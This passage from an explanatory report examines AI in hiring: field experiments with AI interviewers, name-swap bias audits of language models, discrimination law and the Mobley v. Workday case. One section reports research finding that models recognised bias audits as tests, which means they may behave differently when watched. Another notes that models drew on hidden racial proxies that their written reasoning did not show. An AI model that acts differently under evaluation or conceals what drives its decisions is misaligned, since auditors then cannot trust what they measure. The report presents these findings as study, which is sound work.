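These rates come from the August 2025 draft. The September 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports the same 12% increase in offers. According to Zhao and Wei, it also reports 18% increases in both job starts and one-month retention. The revision finds that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

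The gain in retention comes entirely from more people starting work. About 82% of those who started were still there a month later, whether AI or a person had interviewed them, so the AI interviews did not find people who stay longer once they start. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards for applicants interviewed by AI, the additional hires should have left sooner or worked less well, but they did not. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% advantage in retention among people who started the job, but in the draft that figure applies to everyone who accepted an offer.

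PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. On 1 August 2025, after the study was complete, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist and a renewed five-year research partnership. These ties don't affect the random assignment, but they are a reason for independent researchers to repeat the study, and to do so in other kinds of work. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited, for now, to jobs with many applicants and structured interviews.

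### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the result to what they call controlled variance. Recruiters and the AI had the same guide, but the AI followed it more consistently while still adapting its follow-up questions to each person. One recruiter might skip an applicant's reasons for applying, while another might spend most of the call on the commute, so PSG would be comparing people who had answered different questions.

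In the transcripts, half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of the interview guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned online summary of a January 2026 version of the paper, reports that the AI was also more consistent in the order of topics, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.33 for recruiters.

The AI may have produced more offers partly because it ended fewer interviews early. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant did not seem to meet some requirement, such as living close enough to the office. The AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. Applicants had to complete the interview before they could take the test.

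Recruiters in the experiment judged the interviews they held themselves, but when AI held the interview, the recruiter judging it had never spoken to the applicant. Someone who has just had an awkward phone call may judge the applicant more harshly than someone who reads the transcript a few days later. To separate this effect from that of the AI interviewer, researchers would need a group in which one recruiter holds the interview and another judges it.

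Recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores, averaging 2.01 on a three-point scale compared with 1.90 for their own. The difference came from more applicants getting a middle score instead of a low one, while the share with top scores stayed about the same. But recruiters relied less on the scores from AI interviews when making offers. Among people who applied in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points if the recruiter had held the interview and by 4.4 points if the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test.

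### Refusals, faults and reported discrimination

In 5% of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. The AI group's results include these applicants, so the 12% increase in offers already accounts for them. But only about half of eligible applications had a transcript, so the 5% leaves out anyone who avoided the AI by never starting the interview.

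Applicants who answered a survey found the AI less natural to talk to than a human interviewer. They were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend after an AI interview (9.0 out of 10) as after a human one (8.8). Of those interviewed by AI, 3.30% felt the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human.

That last difference is encouraging but is based on few people. In the AI group, 62 of 1,880 respondents reported discrimination, compared with 22 of 368 in the human group. With ten fewer reports in the human group, the rates would have been about equal. Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it. The survey also measured how applicants felt about the conversation, not whether men and women with the same abilities were equally likely to get an offer.

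### Why a choice of interviewer can hurt weaker applicants

When PSG let applicants choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI interviewer, Anna. This was probably largely for convenience, since Anna was available at any hour and could start right after the invitation. The people who picked the AI did slightly worse on the tests, averaging 3.14 on a six-level scale for English, compared with 3.37 for those who picked a recruiter.

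An employer that notices that weaker applicants choose the AI more often can hold that choice against people. Suppose that half of 200 applicants are strong and half are weak, and that 70 of the strong ones and 90 of the weak ones choose the AI. Of the 40 people who choose a human, 30 are strong, or 75%. Of the 160 who choose the AI, 70 are strong, or 44%. The employer would then give an applicant who chose the AI because it fitted around her shifts a 44% chance of being strong, compared with 50% if it had assigned interviewers at random.

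Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled this problem using data from the PSG experiment. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, the effects depend on who understands that the choice is informative:

- If employers ignore the choice, applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better. More people get hired, including more who are unsuitable, and employers lose.
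- If employers use the choice and applicants don't realise it, employers and strong applicants gain, while weak applicants lose.
- If both sides understand, employers and strong applicants gain a little, and weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment.

In simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results.

The two groups at PSG had similar test scores, so a recruiter could infer little about an applicant from the choice. An employer could also hide the choice from recruiters. In PSG's remote interviews, recruiters knew whether an applicant had talked to the AI but not whether the applicant had chosen to. This hid the choice because most people who talked to the AI had not been given one. If every applicant could choose, recruiters would know the choice from the interview itself.

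### More employment, or different people employed?

PSG's clients constantly needed staff, partly because up to 60% of call-centre workers leave each year, by American estimates. Recruiters therefore had no fixed number of jobs to fill and could make an offer to anyone they considered good enough. In that situation, more offers can mean more people in work.

The result changes if the number of vacancies is fixed. Suppose that 20,000 people apply, recruiters interview them all, and 1,126 start work (the experiment's rate of 5.63%), filling every vacancy. If the employer instead has an AI interview half of the applicants, then at the experiment's rates 662 people from the AI half and 563 from the other half would start, a total of 1,225 people for 1,126 jobs. If the employer turns away the same proportion of each group, 608 people from the AI half and 518 from the other half get jobs.

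An experimenter would find almost the same advantage for AI interviews as PSG did. But the same number of people would be employed, and the 45 jobs gained by one half of the applicants would be lost by the other half. If the AI interviewed everybody, the average applicant's chance of getting a job would return to 5.63%. The employer would still benefit, because it could fill its vacancies with about 17,000 interviews instead of 20,000, or hold all 20,000 and be more selective.

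Even with a fixed number of vacancies, total employment could rise if new staff started sooner or stayed longer, but PSG's results give little reason to expect either. Among people who started, retention after a month was the same with and without the AI, and the AI did not speed up hiring. Applicants in the remote group got their interviews sooner, but for those eventually hired, recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after their own. The median time from application to first day at work was 22 days with the AI and 19 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

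PSG was probably somewhere between the two cases. Its offices had general monthly hiring targets, and it competed with other recruitment companies for the same applicants, so some of its additional hires may have left a vacancy open elsewhere. The experiment can't show how many. To find out, researchers would have to vary the share of AI interviews from city to city, as the French and Danish trials did with job search help.

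### Software that asks the questions and grades the answers

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied software that also grades the interview. The software comes from micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the paper's four authors are affiliated. It talks to candidates for 30 to 40 minutes, gives those in technical fields a short coding task, and rates each skill as "not familiar", "junior", "mid-level" or "senior". Human recruiters then draw up a shortlist, and a hiring manager holds the final interview.

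In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the AI interview. A random draw determined whether each applicant's recruiter saw the AI's report or only the CV and an automated CV score. The hiring manager did not see the reports or know which recruiters had. Of the candidates shortlisted without the report, 28.6% passed the final interview. The pass rate was 17.5 percentage points higher among those shortlisted with it.

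In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for a junior web developer job. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Nineteen finalists from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the other group, a difference of 20 percentage points.

Seven people is a small sample, so the benefit could be very large or close to zero. The standard errors are 8.5 points in the first experiment and 11.8 in the second, which give 95% confidence intervals of about 1 to 34 points and about −3 to 43 points.

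The first experiment is also easier to interpret, because everyone in it had completed the AI interview and only the recruiters' information differed. In the second, recruiters in the AI group had almost three times as many applicants for the same number of places. In practice, they considered only those who had finished the interview. Aka and colleagues estimate that the larger pool alone could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 points. Neither experiment tracked how well people did in the job.

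The AI seems to have helped partly by checking what people claimed on their CVs. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one of the three required skills on their CV but got the lowest rating for it. For 7.5%, this was true of all three. An independent developer reviewed 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI in 96% of cases about whether a candidate had shown any knowledge of a skill. This is a good result, but the distinction is an easy one, and the review doesn't show that the AI can tell a mid-level programmer from a senior one.

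The reports were most useful for people with little on their CVs. Aka and colleagues trained models on the platform's past records to predict who passes the final interview. Given one junior candidate who passed and one who failed, the models ranked the one who passed higher 62% of the time without the AI's ratings and 79% of the time with them. For other candidates, the ratings raised accuracy only from 78% to 86%. This supports Ashlagi and colleagues' proposal to help good newcomers by adding a short structured interview before the full evaluation.

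### Who drops out

About 75% of the people invited to micro1's AI interview did not complete it. Women and people with more experience were slightly more likely to drop out, but all the factors the researchers could observe together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out.

How hard people were looking for work may explain more. Five months later, 22% of those who had completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not. The figure was 21% even among those who completed it and failed. Finishing the interview may therefore show an employer that someone is keen to find work. But Aka and colleagues can't tell whether the dropouts were less motivated, had better options or objected to the AI.

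*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), which reports the American trial described earlier, gives a better idea of what puts people off. The researchers randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part. Only 40% of those asked to record answers to five questions did so, even though they could do it whenever they liked.

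Among people whose CVs scored in the top tenth, the recorded interview cut the share who continued from 92% to 44%, about the same drop as for everyone else. Men and women were about equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

Asking for video instead of audio deterred applicants more clearly than AI scoring did, lowering completion by 6 points. To test the effect of scoring, the researchers told some applicants that software would score their recording and others that people would. Completion was 3 points lower with software, which could be chance. However, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a separate experiment in which disclosing that AI would match people with employers cut participation by about a quarter.

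To find out why people disliked recorded interviews, Avery's team showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the job adverts and an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. They rated the recorded interview 6.6 out of 10 for fairness, compared with 7.8 for the live one. They thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants to the recorded interview and 21% to the live one. Their answers imply that they expected about 165 people to complete the recorded interview and 99 the live one.

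Those beliefs could easily change someone's decision. Suppose a job would be worth $10,000 to an applicant and the interview costs her $80 in time and nerves. If she thinks her chance of getting the job is 1 in 100, the interview is worth $100 to her and she does it. If she thinks it is 1 in 165, the interview is worth about $61 and she doesn't. She has no way to check how many people the employer has invited, but she is right that recorded interviews let employers invite far more.

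The software generally predicted applicants' later employment success at least twice as well as recruiters did. It used only the transcripts, not faces or voices, and had learned from over 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they scored the rest. The share of women would also have been over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the software's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists. An employer that adopts both recording and scoring may therefore lose women at the recording step but select more of them at the scoring step.

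### How the costs move to applicants

When a recruiter conducts an interview, the employer spends as much time on it as the applicant does, so it has a reason to invite only people it is seriously considering. An AI interview still takes the applicant's time but costs the employer only a little money. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost at $1.30 to $3.03 per interview, plus a set-up fee of $10,000. An interview by a recruiter costs about $2.48 where wages are low, as in the Philippines, and $6.37 where they are high.

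At the lowest AI price, the software would pay for itself after about 8,500 interviews in a low-wage country and 2,000 in a high-wage one. At the highest price, it would never pay for itself in a low-wage country. The calculation does not include any extra time recruiters need to review interviews they did not conduct.

PSG's applicants would have had an interview anyway, so the AI interview took little or no extra time. At micro1, the interview was an additional step for applicants who would otherwise have spent a few minutes uploading a CV. Aka and colleagues estimate that about 6,400 people spent 4,170 hours on AI interviews in the second experiment. Nineteen people passed the final interview, so applicants collectively spent about 220 hours on AI interviews for each person who passed.

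They also estimate that the AI saved recruiters 78 hours, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. At $55 an hour, the employer saved about $4,300. Applicants lost more than the employer saved if their time was worth more than about $1 an hour. This comparison leaves out the value of choosing better people. Having recruiters hold the same interviews would have cost about $230,000, and the employer would surely have held far fewer.

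An employer could reduce the waste by inviting fewer people and telling them so. Avery's team found that people rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.5 out of 10 when told that only 3% of applicants had been invited, and at 6.5 when told 75%. But the employer would probably use CVs to decide whom to invite, and so leave out many of the newcomers for whom the interview is most useful.

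## Discrimination: how it is defined, measured and litigated

Discrimination law still applies when an employer uses software to choose whom to interview. American law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Disparate impact means using a seemingly neutral practice that selects members of a protected group at a markedly lower rate than others.

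The case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, is a plain example of disparate treatment. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, the company programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant resubmitted the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

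A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) in a lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but it can still lose if it refused an equally good alternative that would have excluded fewer people. The defence is easier in age cases, where the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

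Neither form of discrimination is the same as inaccuracy. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would select men and women at the same rate but would be useless for identifying good candidates. If 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women who apply to a fire brigade can carry an unconscious adult down a ladder, a test that identified those 96 people without error would select women at 0.6 times the rate of men. The brigade would then have to show that its firefighters need this ability.

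### The four-fifths rule

The usual first check for disparate impact comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. It divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If an employer interviews 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the ratio is

28% / 40% = 0.70.

This is below four-fifths, or 0.80, so the employer fails.

Failing the check is evidence of disparate impact but not proof. With 25 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean ten interviews and seven, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, chance would not be a plausible explanation. A large employer can also pass the check despite a real difference. Rates of 40% and 38% give a ratio of 0.95, but with 100,000 applicants in each group the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance. The rule is also lenient when most applicants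 are accepted. If 98% of one group and 90% of another get through a first screening, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group's rejection rate is five times as high.

Hiring in several stages creates a harder case:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes CV screening | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Passes the AI interview | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| Gets the job after a final interview | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |
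| All three | 10% | 7.3% | 0.73 |

Each vendor could truthfully report that its tool passes even though the employer's overall process fails. An assessment under the 1978 guidelines would catch this because it starts with the whole process. In court, though, a plaintiff normally has to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, and here each stage passes on its own. Congress made an exception in 1991 for processes whose parts can't be analyzed separately. An employer also can't use a good overall result to defend a stage that fails. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that promoting enough Black employees in the end did not excuse a test that had disproportionately excluded them earlier.

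Adding up results across vacancies can also hide disparities. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each type of job, the tool selects 30% of both groups overall, so their selection rates appear equal. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford research that found this kind of problem, in which a tool passes an audit in aggregate while systematically screening out some groups.

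### How bias gets into the software

A model trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices behind them. Amazon abandoned an experimental CV-ranking tool that had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A model trained on a company's current staff may similarly learn to favour people who resemble them.

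Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't rule out discrimination, because other details act as proxies for them. Heather Bussing, an employment lawyer, writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that addresses, schools and past employers allow good guesses about a person's race, age, gender and whether they have children.

A career gap can act as a proxy for sex. Suppose that 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap in their CV, and that an employer would interview 40% of applicants from either sex. If the employer adds software that rejects everyone with a gap, it interviews 28% of women (0.7 × 40%) and 36% of men (0.9 × 40%). The ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, although the software has no information about anybody's sex.

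Bias can also arise before anyone applies. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) placed a social media advert for careers in science and technology and asked for it to be shown equally to men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, though women who saw it were no less likely than men to click. The gap arose because other advertisers pay more to reach young women, so a system that bought the cheapest views showed the advert to more men. An employer that audited only its applicants would miss this, since the women who never saw the advert are not in its data.

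### Name-swap audits

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, so the ratio of the Black callback rate to the white one was 0.67.

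The same method works on an LLM and costs far less, because researchers can run one CV through the model under hundreds of names. But it detects only a response to the name itself. Software that rejected everyone with a career gap would pass, because changing the name on a CV from Emily to Greg leaves the gap in place. Passing a name-swap audit is therefore weak evidence that software has no disparate impact.

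In the best-known early audit of this kind of software, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions. The models favored white-associated names in 85.1% of the statistical comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. In some comparisons, they never favored Black men's names over white men's. These percentages measure how consistent the bias was, not how large. A tiny advantage in every occupation would also produce a figure near 100%.

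Later audits tested chat models, with differing results. Jiafu An and co-authors (2025) had five LLMs score about 361,000 fictitious CVs. Women scored higher than men with comparable qualifications, but Black men scored lower. The authors estimated that these differences could change a person's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of 6,006 real American job postings, they made four pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked each model whether to invite the person to a phone screen. Only pairs in which the answers differ reveal bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap in invitation rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage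 points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 big American companies.

None of the newer models significantly favoured white names or men. Several favoured Black names, women, or both:

| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
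| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023. Their test was also rather artificial, because the models saw an employer's name and a job title but no description of the work.

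A preference for Black or female applicants is discrimination under American law, which also protects white people and men. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that white and male plaintiffs do not have to meet a higher standard of proof.

### Why the audits disagree

Audit results depend partly on the context in the prompt. Many audits give a model a CV and a short, bland instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective. Models that had looked unbiased then favoured Black over white applicants and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Selectivity may matter because when a model accepts nearly every applicant, acceptance rates can't differ much between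 groups.

Measured bias may also depend on whether models rate applicants one at a time or rank them side by side. In a 2026 study of charitable aid by Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests individually but penalised some of them when ranking requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 prompts to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a clear difference. In hiring, Black and white applicants' chances of making the shortlist differed by about 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

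Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical CVs under names associated with four racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks to CVs that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply have been the right answer. To get more informative results, the researchers mixed strong and weak CVs and rotated the names among them, so that no request looked like a test on its own. The models volunteered that they were being tested in response to only about 2% of these prompts.

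In these disguised rankings, if Black applicants were at a disadvantage in hiring, it was probably less than about a twentieth of a place in a list of four. Being listed first raised an applicant by about a ninth of a place, at least as much as any measured effect of race. An audit that happened to list white applicants first more often could therefore make an effect of order look like racial bias.

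Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants' ratings seemed to fall by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part of the test were on weaker CVs. When they compared the same CVs, the difference shrank to 0.01.

Their study is reassuring about names, but it used only 12 basic CVs for hiring, and names are a weak cue. An average can also hide differences between kinds of applicant. Hoffmann and colleagues found very little discrimination on average in their test on the freelance marketplace Malt, but the model weighted qualifications differently depending on the person's apparent gender and ethnic origin. If experience raised men's scores more than women's, for instance, junior women could score higher than junior men while senior women scored lower than senior men, and the average gap could be zero.

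A model can also look fair because it isn't really evaluating candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of eight AI platforms, found that some that appeared unbiased were only matching keywords. Others scored a CV lower or higher when it had any name on it, regardless of the group the name suggested.

### Which remedies work

Telling the model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy, but Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions, which had worked in simple tests, failed once the prompt contained realistic details. The models also inferred race from cues such as the college a person had attended, so removing names is not enough. Nothing in the models' written reasoning indicated this, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed.

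Changing the model's internal calculations worked better. As a model processes a CV, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can average these numbers over CVs that suggest a Black applicant and over CVs that suggest a white one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, d, that corresponds to race. In simplified form, the correction replaces each list h with

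h − (h · d) d + b d,

where d has length 1 and b is the midpoint between the two groups. With two numbers instead of thousands, suppose that race is the first number, the midpoint is 2, and the same CV gives (3, 4) under one name and (1, 4) under another. The correction turns both into (2, 4), so the model continues as if the CVs were identical. The second number, which might represent experience, stays the same.

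This usually cut the gap in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. But it requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model from OpenAI or Google can't do it and has to ask the provider to do it.

Such an employer can at least vary the order of applicants and audit the exact prompt, model and question format it uses. It should repeat the audit when the provider replaces the model, since results for one OpenAI model did not hold for the next. To look for disparate impact, it also needs the selection rates of its real applicants.

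### Evidence from real hiring

Whether software makes hiring fairer depends on what it replaces. Mallory Avery, Andreas Leibbrandt and Joseph Vecci ran two field experiments on recruitment in the technology industry, where most applicants are men. In the first, using AI to assess applicants narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates. A survey suggested that women expected less bias from software than from people. In the second, human evaluators scored women lower than men, but the gap closed when they could see each applicant's AI score.

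Together, these effects more than doubled women's share of the top applicants in some cases. The researchers calculated that the software would reduce diversity only if it were substantially biased against women. Avery's later trial with other colleagues, described above, found that recorded interviews deterred women. The findings are compatible because the first concerns who judges an application and the second concerns what applicants have to do. In the Philippine call-centre experiment, applicants interviewed by AI reported less gender discrimination than those interviewed by people.

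Having a human make the final decision, as employers often say they do, offers little protection if that person follows the software. In the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues mentioned earlier, participants chose whom to interview for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they picked candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased recommendations they considered poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates whose race didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

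The participants were not recruiters filling a vacancy, and the simulated bias was sometimes severe. Still, the result agrees with Cowgill's finding that professional screeners tended to defer to a model. Deferring helps women when the model's scores are fairer than the evaluator, as in the technology experiments, and hurts them when the scores are less fair.

### Disability and age

Names usually don't reveal disability or age, so auditors have to use other cues. Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington added disability-related achievements, such as an award and a scholarship, to a CV and asked GPT-4 to compare it with the original. The additions should have made the CV stronger, but GPT-4 ranked the enhanced CV first only about a quarter of the time. Written instructions not to discriminate against disabled people improved the results for five of the six enhanced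 CVs, though not always enough to rank them above the original. GPT-4 is now very old, and there is much less evidence on how current models treat disability than on how they treat race and gender.

Averages are also less useful for detecting disability discrimination, because disabilities differ so much. Software that scores how fluently people speak may reject nearly everyone with a stammer without disadvantaging wheelchair users. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers tests that screen out even one qualified disabled person, so an employer can break the law when disabled applicants do very well on average.

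Graduation dates and career length in a CV indicate an applicant's age. Age can interact with gender. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found that ChatGPT portrayed women as younger and less experienced than men when it wrote CVs, and gave older men the highest scores when it rated CVs. A simple comparison of older and younger applicants could have missed the disadvantage for older women. Age also correlates with experience, which employers may legitimately want, so bias is harder to separate from a reasonable preference in a test of age than in a test that changes only the applicant's name.

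### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American lawsuit about hiring software covers race, sex, age and disability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017, and every employer had turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV lists his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and he argues that software could infer his race and age from it. He also says that personality tests required by some employers disadvantage people with depression.

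Workday replied that it only sells software and that its customers decide whom to hire. Discrimination law covers employers, but it defines an employer to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had delegated a traditional part of their job to it, such as rejecting applicants. The EEOC had argued for this interpretation.

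Lin gave an example of the gap this closes, in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use it don't know, so they have no discriminatory intent, and if the vendor isn't covered, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. But she said that if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

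Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. An LLM that scores people differently because of their names, as in the name-swap audits, seems to be a clear case of treating them differently. Under Lin's reasoning, though, a plaintiff may have to sue for disparate impact if no person intended the difference.

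Lin ruled only that Mobley's claims were plausible enough to proceed. She compared his experience to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all failing to get jobs with one employer. That comparison favors Mobley, because 100 applications from one person share all of that person's other weaknesses. The odds of 100 straight rejections also depend heavily on the jobs. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Black Information Network, 2026) quotes testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one offer per 13 applications. At that rate, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. If each job instead had 254 applicants, the average on Greenhouse, two thirds of people would be.

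In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one common policy that the applicants had allegedly faced, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that they should not be left uninformed about the case just because the alleged discrimination was widespread.

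Most of the rulings in 2026 went against Workday, with some exceptions:

- On 6 March, Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can sue for disparate impact under the federal age discrimination law. As HR Dive (2026) reports, she dismissed a cancer survivor's disability claim but let the plaintiff amend it.
- On 29 May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it.
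- On 22 June, Lin allowed claims under California law and the amended disability claim. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiff now alleged that software can infer illness from medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.
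- In early July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the March ruling on age, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes, which, unlike a collective, can include people who have not signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of these people, that each customer configures the tools differently, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

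Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejection and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating rejections as proof of discrimination, but it doesn't rule discrimination out. Most applications fail at any employer, so older applicants would report much the same experience even if a tool halved their chances. A useful test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features.

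Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The company denies that it does and says its tools consider only qualifications.

### The federal retreat and the states

The federal government has meanwhile stopped pursuing the kind of claim the case rests on. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules as low a priority as possible. According to the order, such rules push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, when they should judge people on merit. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC's guidance on AI and disparate impact, which the agency had cited in support of Mobley, has also disappeared. The Associated Press reported that the EEOC decided in September 2025 to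 close its remaining disparate-impact complaints.

Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that intent is very hard to prove, and even harder when a model has learned its rules from data. An executive order can't repeal the law, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can still sue, as Mobley has. But they now have to find lawyers and pay for experts without the agency's help, which is a serious obstacle in a case that depends on statistics about millions of applications. Lin nevertheless relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view of the age discrimination law in her March 2026 ruling.

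Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems, and a court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

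State laws normally protect only people with some connection to the state. Lin's June ruling could extend California's law much further, because she accepted that it can apply to screening done from Workday's California headquarters even if the applicant and the job are elsewhere. Many other technology companies are also based in California.

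## One screening tool, many employers: the risk of being rejected everywhere

A screening tool can treat every protected group equally and still reject the same people wherever they apply. Suppose a popular CV parser garbles two-column CVs, so that an experienced bookkeeper who used this layout seems never to have had a job. If people use two columns equally often regardless of sex, race or age, the tool passes the four-fifths check. But every employer that uses it rejects the bookkeeper, and she doesn't know why.

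Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many employers use the same screening tool or closely correlated ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. Monoculture and discrimination can also occur together. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

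### Five employers and one error

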